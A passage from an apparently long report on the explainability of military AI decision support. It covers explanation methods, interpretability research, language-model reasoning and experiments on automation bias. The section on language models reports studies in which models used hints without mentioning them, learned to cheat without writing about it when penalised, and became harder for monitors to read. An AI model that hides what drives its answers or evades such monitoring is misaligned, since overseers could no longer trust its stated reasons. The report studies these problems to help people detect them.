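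In the trick against SHAP, the detector sometimes misclassified real cases as artificial, so the disguised program's output matched the original's on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases, depending on the dataset. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of manipulation.

An armed force that buys software from a contractor is much like the regulator that Slack and colleagues imagine, who can run the model but not look inside it. Still, a simple comparison of outputs would expose the disguised programs. They based their predictions for real defendants entirely or almost entirely on race, and anyone who sorted the predictions by race would have noticed. Auditors should therefore check a model's behaviour on real cases as well as the explanations.

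An explanation can also mislead without anyone intending it to, and this is probably the more common danger. LIME might run a network on an input describing a rocket launcher that is moving at 80 kilometres an hour inside a building. The training data contained no such case, so the network's score is close to arbitrary, and LIME builds its explanation partly from scores like that.

### The case for interpretable models

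Rudin concludes from such problems that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black-box models with separate explanations. She argues that any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user does not know which.

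An explanation can match every one of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model calculated them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS uses only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race, in which case the formula predicted the scores without describing how COMPAS produced them. In targeting, an explanation might similarly cite a man's home district when the model had used his phone calls, and the analyst would then check the wrong fact.

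Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent for a form with three entries. A readable model makes it easier to take account of facts that are not in the database. The COMPAS score, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to combine the two, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

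Rudin rejects the common claim that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data that come in a table with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The researchers gained much more by examining the models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and their most accurate final models were simple. Rudin also criticises a chart in DARPA's call for proposals that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose, pointing out that the axes had no units and the curve was not based on data.

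This evidence is good for the areas Rudin has worked in, mainly criminal justice, health care, energy and finance. Ranking plans or scheduling patrols from tables of scores is similar, so an armed force should need a strong reason to buy a black box for those tasks. Rudin proposes that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well, a rule that would suit a procurement contract. A weaker version would only require the seller to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

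A model's calculation is harder to explain when the input is an image. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but maintains that designers can build some interpretability into the network without losing accuracy, for instance by having it compare a new case with stored ones. An analyst could then see that the network classified an object as a launcher because its rear end resembled that of a launcher in the training data. This is more informative than a heat map, but the analyst still can't tell why the network rates two patches of pixels as similar.

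Rules have the same difficulty. "If the vehicle is under netting and near a base, flag it" is readable, but a program has to detect the netting in the video, and that program will almost certainly be a neural network. A readable rule may then only move the opaque step to an earlier stage. This is still useful, because a person can't check a score of 0.8 but can check the video for netting.

Even when the network is more accurate than a list of rules, the rules can lead to fewer wrong decisions if users catch more of their mistakes. Suppose the network misidentifies 5 ambulances in 100 and the rules misidentify 10. If users could see which rule applied and caught six of those ten mistakes, but caught none of the network's, the rules would lead to four wrong decisions and the network to five. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether people do catch mistakes this way.

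The risk that people will game a model they can read is a good reason to keep a military model's rules from the enemy, but not from the analysts, lawyers and investigators on one's own side. Sellers of black-box models use this risk to argue against readable models. Rudin replies that a well-designed model rewards real improvement. For example, a borrower who raises a well-designed credit score has become a better borrower. Her reply is weaker in war, because an enemy who learns that changing SIM cards raises suspicion will stop changing them and be no less dangerous.

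### Studying the network itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what a network's parts do, rather than approximating the network from outside. They began with single neurons, but found that many respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). One neuron in the image model Inception v1, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The common explanation was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network.

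Several groups returned to studying neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explaining a language model's behaviour takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

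Neurons in many language models can have positive or negative outputs, and Cammarata counts these two halves of a neuron separately. A preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that roughly 90 per cent of the halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and weaker tools. The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as "one job" and on how many weak responses the researcher ignores, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

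Later experiments support part of it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using that description, a second model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

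*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem to cover two unrelated topics, but its effect is the same in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

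*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that other researchers are less impressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but does not think it greatly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent do not directly contradict each other, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that the role of combinations of neurons is an open question.

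### What this offers the user of one recommendation

The number of neurons involved is a practical obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, extends Goodfire's test to 23 models and reports how many neurons each must keep active to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each neuron had a clear description and an analyst read one per second, a single token in the largest model would take 79 hours. The post is the account's first and should be treated with some caution, but even a tenth as many descriptions would be far too many to read.

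Software can pick out the neurons that mattered most, as Arora and colleagues do when they trace the path from input to output. The analyst would then see a short list, perhaps "military vehicles", "night" and the name of a district. This list is a summary, so somebody has to test whether what it omits could have changed the recommendation. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, so a short list may well omit something important.

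Engineers can use this research sooner than operators can. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that developers had deliberately trained into a model. An armed force could have its own engineers look for such behaviours before it accepts a system, or check whether a neuron that responds to the name of an ethnic group affects the target score. They would need the model's weights and would have to repeat at least part of the work after each update. In the same paper, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

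Even a complete and faithful account of a network's calculation can trace a recommendation only as far back as the network's inputs. If a network had recommended the school in Minab as a target, such an account might have traced the score to the label "military facility", but it would not have shown that the label was false.

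## Recommendations written by language models

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, which a planner can read far more easily than Shapley values or a list of neurons. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as the recommendation, so the stated reasons may not match what led to the advice.

### How a model writes advice and reasons

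A language model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. To summarise intelligence, the software usually first searches a database for relevant reports and copies passages from them into the prompt. The model then continues the text with a summary. Drafting a plan works the same way, except that the prompt also contains the goal and the available units.

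*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks that companies and officials have proposed for military AI, including summarising news coverage, pairing weapons with targets and generating courses of action. Some early demonstrations offered most of these functions in a single chat window, which could also send commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues consider this breadth dangerous because users will probably give the software tasks that nobody has tested it for.

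Suppose a model writes "Draw the fuel from Depot North" and then gives a reason. Because the choice came first, the written reason cannot have produced it, though the same consideration may have played a part. Many newer models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when generating the rest. But the network also does a great deal of calculation for each token, and the text need not record all of it.

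Readers may find an answer convincing even when it does not show its basis. For *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues collected 240 answers to decision-support prompts, including some about whether to engage an enemy ship or retreat. On five-point scales, raters gave the answers averages between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for how easily a reader could act on them, but only 2.43 for how openly they showed their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters rarely agreed, however. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 across the scales. The exact averages therefore mean little, but it is worrying that people who read the same answer could not agree on whether it showed its basis.

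### Claude's reported role in Maven

The best-known military use of a language model is the use of Anthropic's Claude in Maven. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. In March 2026 the Washington Post, citing two unnamed people, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles.

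Claude has a smaller role in other accounts. Albergotti describes it as a tool that scans and summarises documents for Maven, and presents planning as a future use. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, since Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. It cites Economist journalist Shashank Joshi's view that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps Maven's other parts work together.

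These accounts may be compatible, because the Post's sentence is about Maven and Claude combined. An object detector could have found a site, another program could have ranked it, and Claude could have written the paragraph the analyst read. None of the accounts shows which component did what for any particular target. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, discussed replacing the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations. But the details of what Claude did come from unnamed people and outside analysts, and George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that, early in the war, the Pentagon had not explained them.

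Even if Claude only summarised documents, it could have influenced which targets people approved. A summary can omit an analyst's doubts as easily as a database field can, or leave out the one report that mentions a school.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both statements can be true if the later use was outside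 Maven. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that month that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

A change of model affects transparency, though operations may well have continued smoothly. Analysts who had learned what Claude tends to leave out of a summary had to start again, and tests of how honestly Claude explains itself reveal little about ChatGPT or Grok.

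### Three checks on a cited source

A model can cite sources for its reasons, and a reviewer can then check whether each source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it influenced the recommendation. A source can pass one of these checks and fail another.

A brigade needs fuel by evening, and Depot East is the nearer of two depots. The software gives a language model a stock list, a route report dated 3 May, and an email in which the brigade's commander calls Depot East "hopeless". The model writes, "Draw the fuel from Depot North. Heavy trucks cannot use the road from Depot East (route report, 3 May)."

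The planner first checks that the cited route report of 3 May exists, and finds it. Language models sometimes invent references, so this check is worth doing, and software can do it automatically by matching each citation to the database. In 2023 a New York court imposed a $5,000 fine on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

The planner then opens the report and reads that the road is closed to heavy trucks between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The convoy would travel in the afternoon, so the report does not support the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines and found that only 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Current models probably do better, but a planner who only checks that the link opens will miss the remaining errors.

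To check for influence, engineers run the same request many times with different versions of the files.

| Files given to the model | Runs that recommend Depot North |
|---|---|
| Original files | 19 of 20 |
| Route report changed: road open at all hours | 18 of 20 |
| Original route report, email deleted | 6 of 20 |

Changing the cited report to say that the road is open has almost no effect on the recommendation. The model still recommends Depot North and gives another reason, such as shorter queues. Deleting the email with the commander's remark has a large effect, although the model never mentioned the email. Depot North may still be the right choice, since the commander may have good grounds for the remark. But a planner who trusts the written reason will call the route office about the road instead of asking what is wrong with Depot East, which would be more useful.

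A recommendation can pass all three checks and still be wrong if its source is false, as the database entry for the school in Minab was. An enemy could also plant a false document for the software to find. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) mentions this kind of corruption as a risk of systems that retrieve documents.

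### How researchers test faithfulness

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the answer. Researchers usually test this much as the engineers tested the email. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers look for the hint in the model's reasoning:

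faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that changed to match the hint)

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25 per cent.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a message that presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models mentioned the hints less often when the questions were harder. Turpin and colleagues had found the same weakness in older models in 2023. When the right answer to the example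 questions was always "A", the models chose "A" more often but almost never mentioned the pattern.

The results show that a factor can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. A planner therefore cannot assume that an email had no effect on a recommendation because the justification does not mention it. The tests used exam questions with planted hints, so the results do not mean that three quarters of the reasons in a military report are false.

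A test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who suspects every answer will catch all the influenced ones. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, therefore scores a monitor, which may be another model, by multiplying the share of influenced answers it detects by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0.

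Besides adding hints, Guan and colleagues test whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning how it solved a problem and whether its answer has some property, such as being a cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than reading its actions and answers alone, and that longer reasoning is generally more informative. Written reasoning is therefore useful but incomplete evidence.

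Some researchers had hoped that a model's written reasoning would be complete enough for monitoring when a problem is too hard to solve without writing the steps down, because the model then has to use the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests this idea on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, at three levels of reliance on written reasoning. Monitoring failed in some cases at every level. The fuel example suggests how this can happen. A model may have to write out the litres and distances to add them up correctly, and still leave out the email that decided the matter.

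Reviewers can learn more if they can look inside the model. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in words with models that reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read. They tried to detect whether a model had relied on a hint when answering mathematics problems and general questions. Their success depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words. An armed force that can only send prompts to a contractor's server does not have that access.

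### Models that need less visible reasoning

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models are harder to monitor. An armed force that switches to a more capable model to get better plans may therefore get less informative reasons for them.

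Developers can work against this trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for including as much information as possible about its coming answer in its reasoning. On three benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting the model's safety-related behaviour. But a reader may be able to predict the answer from the reasoning without learning what caused it. For example, if the reasoning argues strongly for Depot North, a reader can predict that the model will recommend Depot North, even if those arguments had no effect on the recommendation.

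Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that when developers penalise a model for reasoning that reveals cheating, the model can learn to cheat without writing about it. A contractor who trains a model to write reasons that reviewers like could accidentally cause a similar problem.

### Why plans are harder to verify than identifications

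If software identifies an object as a tank, someone can, in principle, check whether it is one. Testers can also collect 1,000 images of known objects and count the software's mistakes. A plan can't be checked this way, because a commander carries out only one of the options and never learns how the others would have turned out. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that bad reasoning may have produced a plan that worked.

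Forecasts are easier to score when they include probabilities, but a reliable score requires many forecasts. Suppose a system gives each of its plans a 70 per cent chance of success when the true chance is 50 per cent. After ten operations, there is a 17 per cent chance that seven or more have succeeded, which would make the system look well calibrated. After 20, the chance that 14 or more have succeeded is about 6 per cent. Few commanders carry out 20 comparable operations with the same software, and the enemy adapts between operations.

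A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a model predicts an ambush on the southern road and the convoy goes north, no ambush takes place, and nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. Vague wording makes predictions even harder to check. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who attacked the Persians after an oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did, and the empire he destroyed was his own. Almost any outcome would similarly fit a model's prediction that "this operation is likely to weaken the enemy."

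Nobody can prove that a language model's plan is right, but the same is true of plans from human planners and older computer models. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of battles have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Even weather forecasts, which rest on physical laws and abundant data, are reliable for only about a week. It would be unfair to reject a language model's plan just because it can't be proven right. But an unaided human planner produces a few plans a week, while software can produce dozens in an hour, which leaves people less time to question each one.

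Pfaff proposes that commanders judge how well the whole team of people and software notices changes, finds plausible explanations and corrects itself, as well as whether the model is reliable. This could help a commander decide over several months whether to keep using a system, but it helps much less in deciding whether to accept a given night's plan. The team also has to correct itself using the same ambiguous outcomes that make plans hard to verify.

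Some questions about a plan have right answers that can be found with a calculator or a map, such as whether there is enough fuel, whether a bridge can carry the trucks, and whether two units need the same road at the same time. Conventional software can check these points in a language model's draft, which leaves the staff more time for what no software can verify, such as how the enemy will react.

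### Source links, structured arguments and repeated runs

Source links are the easiest remedy. Braga and colleagues want every recommendation to come with a justification that users can trace to the data the system consulted. They would measure traceability as the share of recommendations that have a complete chain of evidence. Nobody has yet tested a prototype. The advice about Depot North would also count as fully traceable, since its link leads to a real report. Links help users check more quickly whether a source exists and supports the claim, but not whether it influenced the recommendation.

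A structured argument breaks the justification into separate claims, each with its evidence and assumptions. In the fuel example, the model would have to fill in a line such as "The road is closed to heavy trucks during these hours: ___". The planner would then immediately see the mismatch with an afternoon convoy. The format could also require the strongest argument for the rejected option, which might have included the fact that Depot East is nearer. But a model can fill in a form as fluently as it writes a paragraph, and the entries may have as little to do with its choice as the paragraph would.

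Running the model repeatedly shows how stable its advice is. If it recommends Depot North in only 11 of 20 runs, the planner learns that the files do not settle the question, which a single confident answer would have hidden. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence because the runs may all share one error, as rival models may.

Of these remedies, only rerunning the model with changed files tests what influenced its recommendation, and the number of runs rises quickly with the number of documents. If a plan draws on 300 documents, running the model 20 times without each one takes 6,000 runs. Engineers can save time by deleting half the documents, seeing whether the recommendation changes, and then repeating the search within the half that mattered. This takes about nine rounds, or 180 runs, which is feasible for a staff with a day to spare but not for an air-defence crew. The shortcut assumes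 that a single document was responsible. If two documents in different halves would each have been enough to produce the recommendation, deleting either half changes nothing, and the search misses both.

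## How explanations change people's decisions

Automation bias, or relying too much on automated advice, leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system gave no alert. For example, an officer may approve a strike on a school because the software labels it a barracks. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. An officer with this tendency may dismiss a correct warning that a supposed barracks is a school.

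An explanation, like a display, should help people tell sound advice from unsound. If it only raised their trust, it would help an officer who is too reluctant to follow the AI, but it would make an officer who already follows it too readily more dangerous.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Writers on law and ethics often assume that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends without questioning it. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They recreated the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the method as a survey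 with simulated scenarios, in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts.

In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and that it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, describes the effect of added information more cautiously, stating that explanatory features "reduced" aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's advice.

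According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the extra information was three pieces of source data for each strike, which appeared only in the second experiment. If that is right, the estimated effect of the information comes from comparing two separate experiments, and differences between the two groups of soldiers may explain part of it.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but the comparison with human analysts can't rule it out. Suppose officers approve 60 of every 100 unsound strikes that software proposes, and 70 of every 100 that human analysts propose. The officers would be more averse to the software than to the analysts, but would still approve far too many of its mistakes.

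The soldiers' extra caution about collateral damage may not have been a mistake either. Rejecting software's advice is a bias only if the software is at least as good as the analysts. A soldier with no evidence of that could reasonably want a human source before approving a strike that is likely to kill civilians.

### Does more approval mean better judgement?

Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, 80 of them sound and 20 unsound. Officers approve 54 of the 100 when the system gives no explanation and 64 when it does. The table shows two ways this increase could happen.

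| | Sound strikes approved (of 80) | Unsound strikes approved (of 20) | Total approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 6 | 54 | 62 |
| Explanation, outcome A | 62 | 2 | 64 | 80 |
| Explanation, outcome B | 54 | 10 | 64 | 64 |

Right decisions are the sound strikes that officers approve plus the unsound ones they reject. In outcome A, the explanation helps officers distinguish sound strikes from unsound ones. In outcome B, it mostly makes them more likely to approve any strike, and the number of unsound strikes they approve rises from 6 to 10. An experimenter who counts only approvals can't tell which outcome occurred. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because it rises slightly in outcome B.

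*Black Box Warfare* mainly reports how willing soldiers were to approve strikes. Its results are good evidence that more information changes how soldiers treat a machine's advice, but they do not show that the soldiers' judgment improved. The finding about more thoughtful evaluation is encouraging, though soldiers can think carefully about a strike and still approve it wrongly.

Accuracy is hard to measure in this kind of experiment because experts may disagree about the right answer, for example about whether a commander's death would justify the expected civilian deaths. Researchers could avoid the problem by planting a clear error in some scenarios, such as a source that describes a different building, and counting how many soldiers notice it with and without the explanation.

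### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and had to identify it as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. An algorithm or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice.

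In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. The public did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. These totals include trials where the algorithm was right. A second analysis covers only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets followed the wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of those trials (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

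Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion looks doubtful because the totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are about equal to the number of all easier trials with an algorithm, so they seem to include those in which the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

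The cadets changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still undergoing tests (4.6 per cent). Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both conditions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Favouring the better-tested adviser would be sensible outside a laboratory, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had made both kinds of adviser equally reliable.

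Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot show that it does. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice against the public's 52. They also took part in 2025, whereas the public took part in 2022, before AI chatbots became widely familiar. The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that survey to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. It found a pattern of automation bias in which a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident and more knowledge corrects this. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, which may explain some of their advantage.

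The participants were cadets with an average age of about 23, and none had spent years working with a targeting system. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The researchers did not vary how much explanation came with the advice, so the study offers no direct evidence about the effect of explanations.

### Australian cadets and labels on a video

Advice can also fail to influence people. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched 12 short films in which an unknown person approached friendly troops carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera. They could click the mouse to shoot, but only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those produced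 by object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also told the trainees beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

Participants could not always judge the films correctly by eye. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their estimates for the sharper films in one series imply that a typical participant decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person in the film held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the person held a camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes, but they apparently prevented few.

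A small effect could still have gone undetected. For the same films, the estimated effect of correct labels is zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that the labels could have raised the odds of a correct decision by half or cut them by a third. The labels also came without reasons. A trainee who sees a box marked "rifle" around a camera learns how the software classified the object but can check that only against the picture, which was already on the screen.

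### What explanations do to accuracy

Civilian experiments suggest that outcome B in the table is a real risk. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews several in which people accepted an AI's recommendation more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

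The effect on decisions then depends on how often the AI's recommendations are sound. In outcome B, officers approve a larger share of the sound strikes (67.5 per cent instead of 60) and of the unsound ones (50 per cent instead of 30). When 80 of 100 recommendations are sound, the number of right decisions rises from 62 to 64. If only 50 were sound and officers approved the same shares, it would fall from 65 to about 59. An explanation that improves decisions in a test with a reliable system could therefore worsen them when the system is used in conditions it was not built for.

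Other experiments found that explanations had little effect. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that this is largely because many participants hardly engage with the explanation. Those who do may become too confident. Miller cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which this happened even when the explanations contained no useful information. But in some experiments, including some of the display experiments with unmanned vehicles, seeing the reasoning helped people catch mistakes.

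In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. They found that, on average, people with AI support did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as commanders do with a list of targets. Adding explanations to the AI's output made no significant difference.

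Averages like these can hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. Researchers can detect such a change with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before saying yes. Its two measures are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of sound strikes that officers approve, and F is the share of unsound ones. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.6) is about 0.25. A higher d′ means officers are better at telling sound strikes from unsound ones, and a lower c means they require less evidence to approve a strike. Without an explanation, the officers in the table have H = 0.60 and F = 0.30, which gives d′ = 0.78 and c = 0.14. In outcome A, d′ rises to 2.04. In outcome B, d′ falls to 0.45 and c to −0.23, so the officers distinguish the strikes less well and approve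 them more readily.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme linked some of them. Some worked alone, while others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Compared with working without AI, the threshold c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty.

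A doctor screening for a dangerous disease may want a lower threshold for evidence, because missing a case does more harm than an unnecessary second test. But an officer who needs less evidence to call a building a barracks will attack more civilian buildings by mistake, and readers could not see this in a report that gives only overall accuracy.

Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not prevent people from shifting their threshold, because participants who knew more about the task did better at it but shifted just as much. However, all the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so an experienced targeting officer may respond differently.

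### Context before the recommendation

If people skim explanations, a designer can try to get them thinking about the case before they see the advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), 180 online participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some first saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of these also had to answer questions about it. The rest saw only charts of the proposed landing path. All of them made an initial decision, then saw the computer's recommendation and made a final one.

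For half of the participants, the computer was right only 60 per cent of the time. The more context these participants had, the less often they agreed with its wrong advice, though even the best-informed still agreed with it roughly 40 per cent of the time. They also reported more effort and mental demand. The participants had no time limit, so the results do not show whether the benefit would hold under time pressure.

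It is less clear from the experiment whether the order mattered. Participants who did not see the context first never saw it at all, so the benefit may have come from having the information. The context also included the weather, which affected the computer's errors. A targeting officer would get a similar benefit from a recent picture of children in a yard, but not from a "context" screen that repeats an old database entry.

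### Making people judge first

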